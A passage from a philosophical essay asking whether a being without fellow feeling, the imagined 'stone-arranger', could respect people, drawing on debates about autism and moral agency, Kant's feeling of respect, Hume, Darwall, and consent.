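A second study that Dineen discusses is just as hard to interpret. Autistic children judged which characters in a story were naughty and which were nice, and they judged harming others more severely than non-autistic children did. But when the autistic children later played games with the naughty and nice children, they treated both alike, while the non-autistic children were more likely to cooperate with the nice ones. Dineen suggests that the autistic children may not have expected a naughty child to be naughty again, or may have thought that everyone deserved the same treatment.

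The philosopher Victoria McGeer agrees with Kennett that empathy is not the only source of morality, but denies that the other source is reason alone. She thinks autistic people's concern with rules comes from a strong desire for order, which is itself emotional. According to *Caring and Empathy* (Driver 2010), McGeer distinguishes compassion for others from concern about one's place in society and concern about the order of the universe. If she is right, more than one kind of emotion can lead people to morality, and only one kind needs fellow feeling.

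McGeer's account also raises a difficulty for relying on rules. Someone who follows a rule for the sake of order may miss its purpose and, for example, send a man who has fainted to the back of the queue. *Moral Agency, Rules, and Temporality* (Coelho, Bonatti and colleagues, 2022) reports a related doubt about whether autistic people follow moral rules because they think the rules apply to everybody or because they are adapting to local convention. We could ask the same about most people. McGeer does not think that autistic people treat all rules alike, since upbringing and emotion make some matter more to them. The stone-arranger, whose emotions are about heaps, might lack this guidance.

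Michael Slote, who bases morality on empathic caring, answers Kennett differently. He thinks some autistic people may be capable of empathy even if they miss certain social cues, and he mentions the strong emotional connection many have with animals. He suspects that the people in Kennett's examples mostly wanted to fit in or please those around them, which he doesn't regard as genuine moral motivation.

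Slote's answer is difficult to test. If an autistic person has empathy, her good behaviour supports his theory, and if she lacks it, he can say her motive was not moral. Wanting to fit in is also a common human motive. If a man gives up his seat on a bus partly to avoid the other passengers' looks, we don't usually conclude that he has no morals.

Driver shares Slote's view that morality begins with feeling or desire, but she thinks he asks for too much. A doctor sorting the wounded after a disaster has to avoid feeling what his patients feel, or he would be too overwhelmed to treat them. Driver thinks it is enough to care about doing the right thing and to be able to reflect on one's motives and correct them. Catching others' emotions may be a stage in how humans learn to care, but she doesn't think every moral agent has to do it.

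A stone-arranger that cared about doing right by people could therefore satisfy both Driver and Kennett. However, Kennett thinks its caring could come from reason, while Driver thinks reason can correct a basic desire but not supply one.

Coelho and colleagues tried to settle the matter by analysing ten autobiographies by autistic people. They found that the writers empathised with others, though differently from non-autistic people, and concluded that emotion drives moral action. But people who write and publish their life stories may be unusually interested in feelings. Most of the writers were also diagnosed in the 1990s or early 2000s, after growing up with no explanation of why others found them odd. And since they had feelings as well as principles, their accounts don't show what somebody with only the principles would do.

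### Objections to using autism as a test

Some autistic people object to the whole discussion. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?*, a post by an autistic writer, criticises philosophers who argue that autistic people lack full moral agency because they supposedly lack empathy. It singles out Deborah Barnbaum's book *The Ethics of Autism* for placing autistic people outside the moral community. The writer thinks that the evidence for the supposed deficit is weak and that misunderstanding goes both ways, as the double empathy problem would predict. If moral agency requires empathy, then non-autistic people must have limited moral agency in their dealings with autistic people, which the post calls a "double moral agency problem".

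The post's writer suspects that non-autistic people have the more serious limitation, because they can get through life without thinking about what autistic people need. As evidence, the writer cites discrimination, abuse and public sympathy for parents who have killed their autistic children.

The post also relies on studies suggesting that autistic people get on better with one another than non-autistic people get on with them. The larger storytelling experiment of 2025 gives that claim mixed support at best, since groups that combined autistic and non-autistic people passed on information as well as the other groups did. But the moral point doesn't depend on that claim, because people can fail to respect somebody they understand, and a group with more power has more opportunity to do so.

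Even sympathetic papers sometimes have the faults the post complains about. Bollard, for instance, quotes a description of autistic people as indifferent to others' distress before arguing that they aren't. She also uses Grandin's failure to offer a tired and thirsty visitor a drink as evidence of impaired understanding, though plenty of non-autistic hosts have done the same.

Autistic people also have human emotions, so they are a poor model for the stone-arranger. Even if Kennett were right about all of them, their case would show at most that someone with human emotions can be moral without sharing other people's.

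### Kant's feeling of respect

In a footnote to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes respect as a feeling that reason itself produces when we recognise that a moral law binds us. Inclination and fear, by contrast, come from how things affect us. A man who wants to lie and sees that he must not may feel humbled, because the law overrides something he wanted.

Kant also used "respect" in a plainer sense, to mean a policy rather than a feeling. He held that we have no duty to feel respect for others, but that we owe it to them to limit our self-esteem by the dignity of humanity in them. This rules out contempt, arrogance, slander and mockery, most of which come from wanting to think well of ourselves by putting someone else down. The stone-arranger is tempted by its stones and may have no such wish, so it could find this part of Kant's morality easier than many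 people do.

Commentators disagree about how closely the feeling of respect and the policy of respect are connected. According to an overview on PhilPapers, Kant describes them as identical. Kriegel and Timmons, in *The Phenomenology of Kantian Respect for Persons*, treat respect as an emotion that has a role in how the mind works and a distinctive feel. Some other philosophers think we can acknowledge that somebody is a person and still not respect her until we emotionally experience her value.

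If any of these views is right, a being with no feelings might be incapable of respect. But none of them makes fellow feeling necessary for respect. The man who feels that he must not lie to his neighbour doesn't have to feel what his neighbour feels. The stone-arranger is capable of strong feelings, so it might also be capable of feeling that it must not lie.

Kant would have expected the stone-arranger to be capable of respect. He held that moral laws apply to all rational beings, so he refused to base them on human nature. He thought the word "ought" applies only to rational beings whose desires can conflict with the law, and that a being without sensibility could not feel respect for the law. The stone-arranger can reason, and its desire for other people's stones can conflict with the law, so it has everything Kant thought was needed. It would also be a person in his sense, and the townspeople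 would owe it respect too.

All this assumes that reason can produce a feeling that moves people to act, which Hume denied. Suppose the stone-arranger followed every step of Kant's argument, agreed that the stones were Ruth's, and felt nothing. A Kantian would have to say that its reason was not working properly, while a Humean would say that its reason was fine but it lacked a desire. Experiments on humans could not easily decide between these views, because nearly all humans have had both reason and fellow feeling since childhood.

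### What could move the stone-arranger

If Hume was right, the stone-arranger would need a motive from among its existing drives. One candidate is a dislike of inconsistency. When a child kicks over the stone-arranger's heap, it thinks he should have stopped, because the heap mattered to it. But the row of stones on the grave matters to Ruth. If mattering to somebody is a reason to leave stones alone, the stone-arranger has a reason to leave hers alone.

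Kant makes much the same argument in the *Groundwork*. Each of us regards our own existence as an end in itself, and every other rational being does so on the same grounds, so we must all treat one another as ends. Many critics see a gap in this argument. The stone-arranger could become consistent by giving up its complaint against the child. It could then put up a fence, treat children as a hazard like bad weather, and take Ruth's stones without contradicting itself. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard has conceded that a rational agent's relation to herself does not, on its own, show that she owes anything to another person.

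Schafer (2024), in *Kant under the Bodhi Tree?*, replies that the gap appears only if we assume that Kant starts from each person's relation to herself. On Schafer's reading, reason must respect reason itself, wherever it occurs, so it has no grounds to favour the stone-arranger's reason over Ruth's. This closes the gap but has a drawback. Ruth might be glad that the stone-arranger respected the reason in her, but she might also notice that it would respect the same thing in anyone. Schafer accepts a version of this worry, and thinks the real danger for Kant's ethics is paying too little attention to individuals, not too much.

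Another possible motive is a love of order among agents. The stone-arranger might come to enjoy a town where everybody keeps to their own plot and keeps their promises, as it enjoys a well-built heap. This resembles the desire McGeer describes, and it would make the stone-arranger a reliable neighbour. But the stone-arranger would see Ruth as part of the pattern, somewhat like a stone. If she changed her mind and wanted the row moved, it might try to stop her.

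The being might instead want people to get what they choose, whatever that is. This desire comes closest to respect, because the being would follow Ruth's decisions rather than its own idea of what was good for her. But it could also satisfy the desire by changing her choices. For example, it could get the stones by persuading her on a lonely Sunday to want them gone, and she would still be getting what she chose.

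Both motives also treat people's claims as things to have more of. Suppose a boy means to steal a stone from each of two other graves, and will stop if the stone-arranger gives him one of Ruth's. The table shows what each motive would probably lead it to do:

| What moves it | Nobody will find out | Ruth says it may have a stone | Taking one of Ruth's would prevent two thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of reprisal | Takes one | Takes one | Takes one only if this benefits it |
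| Love of order among agents | Leaves them | Might refuse | Takes one |
| Wanting people to get what they choose | Leaves them | Takes one | Takes one |
| Recognition respect | Leaves them | Takes one | Leaves them, or asks Ruth first |

The last column best separates recognition respect from the other motives. A being that wants fewer thefts, or fewer disappointed owners, will accept one to prevent two, but a being that respects Ruth regards the stones as hers to give up, even when taking them would serve a good cause. It might make an exception if lives were at stake, but it would know that it owed her an explanation.

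In *Morality from the second-person standpoint*, Darwall (2006) raises a more general objection to basing obligation on a desire. T. M. Scanlon first based morality on people's desire to justify themselves to others, and later on the value of relations of mutual respect. Darwall replies that both give reasons of the wrong kind. If the stone-arranger leaves Ruth's stones alone because it likes order, it has no reason to leave them alone on a day when it doesn't care about order, even though they are still hers.

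This explains convincingly why Ruth has a claim, but not how anybody comes to recognise one. A boy may stop taking his sister's things because his mother praises him for it. At thirty he leaves them alone because they are hers, and nobody thinks the praise makes his respect an imitation. A love of order could lead the stone-arranger to respect in the same way. If it began by enjoying a tidy town and ended by doing what Ruth said about her stones even when this made the town less tidy, it would have come to respect her. If it always chose tidiness over her wishes, its politeness would only have been an imitation of respect.

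### What counts as harm, insult or consent

A being with the right motive could still treat people badly by mistake. To respect Ruth, the stone-arranger has to know what would wrong her, and much of this depends on how humans feel. It might straighten the row of stones on the grave as a favour, not knowing that her husband's brother had laid the crooked one. At the funeral it might praise the granite of the headstone. If she were clearing out the shed and told it to take whatever it liked, it might interpret her literally and take her husband's walking stick.

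Humans make such mistakes too. Bollard describes Jerry, an autistic fourteen-year-old on a family trip, who walked ten miles back to the hotel without telling anyone. His family searched for him all day. He gave no weight to something that mattered a great deal to them, but he showed them no contempt, because he had not realised they would worry.

Rules can prevent some of these mistakes. "Don't touch anything on a grave" is easy to learn, and it would have saved the crooked stone. Consent is harder because the same words can mean different things. "Help yourself" may be a real offer, or it may be a courtesy that the guest is expected to decline. Most people tell the difference partly by knowing how they would feel if somebody took them at their word.

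### Asking instead of feeling

The stone-arranger could ask Ruth whether she really meant it. Asking has an advantage over even a very good guess because it leaves the decision to her. Suppose the stone-arranger can predict correctly 99 times in 100 whether she would agree to something. If it takes a stone because it predicts she would agree, it has still made the choice for her. Friends do borrow each other's ladders without asking, but they have usually had years to settle which things they may borrow.

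People who share a feeling are also more likely to assume they needn't ask. Ruth's cousin threw her stones away out of concern for her chest. Sinclair, by contrast, described having to develop "a separate translation code for every person" Sinclair met. That is hard work, but Sinclair assumed much less about other people than the cousin did. One reader of the Critical Neurodiversity post suggests that people who often have to understand minds unlike their own may become better at it than those who rarely need to.

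Asking has limits, though. The sobbing person Sinclair met could not answer questions, and neither can an unconscious person. Ruth may say yes because she is tired or afraid of seeming mean. The question itself may be insulting, as it would be if the stone-arranger asked for the beach stones on the day of the funeral. And the stone-arranger can ask only if it notices there is something to ask about.

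The stone-arranger could reduce most of these problems with a few habits. It could leave other people's things alone unless somebody had clearly told it otherwise, since it loses little by leaving a stone behind and may hurt Ruth badly by taking one of hers. It could ask her on an ordinary day what she would want done in a bad week, and ask the groundskeeper which questions would hurt her. It could also treat a reluctant yes as a no, once it had learned from other people what reluctance sounds like.

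These habits work best where respect requires leaving people alone. Many philosophers think respect also requires helping people with what they have chosen to do, in which case doing nothing can also be a failure. If the stone-arranger found Ruth on her knees at the grave, unable to speak, it would have no time to ask anyone what widows need. It might not know whether to touch her, sit beside her or go away. It could still fetch her cousin from the car and keep him away from the stones.
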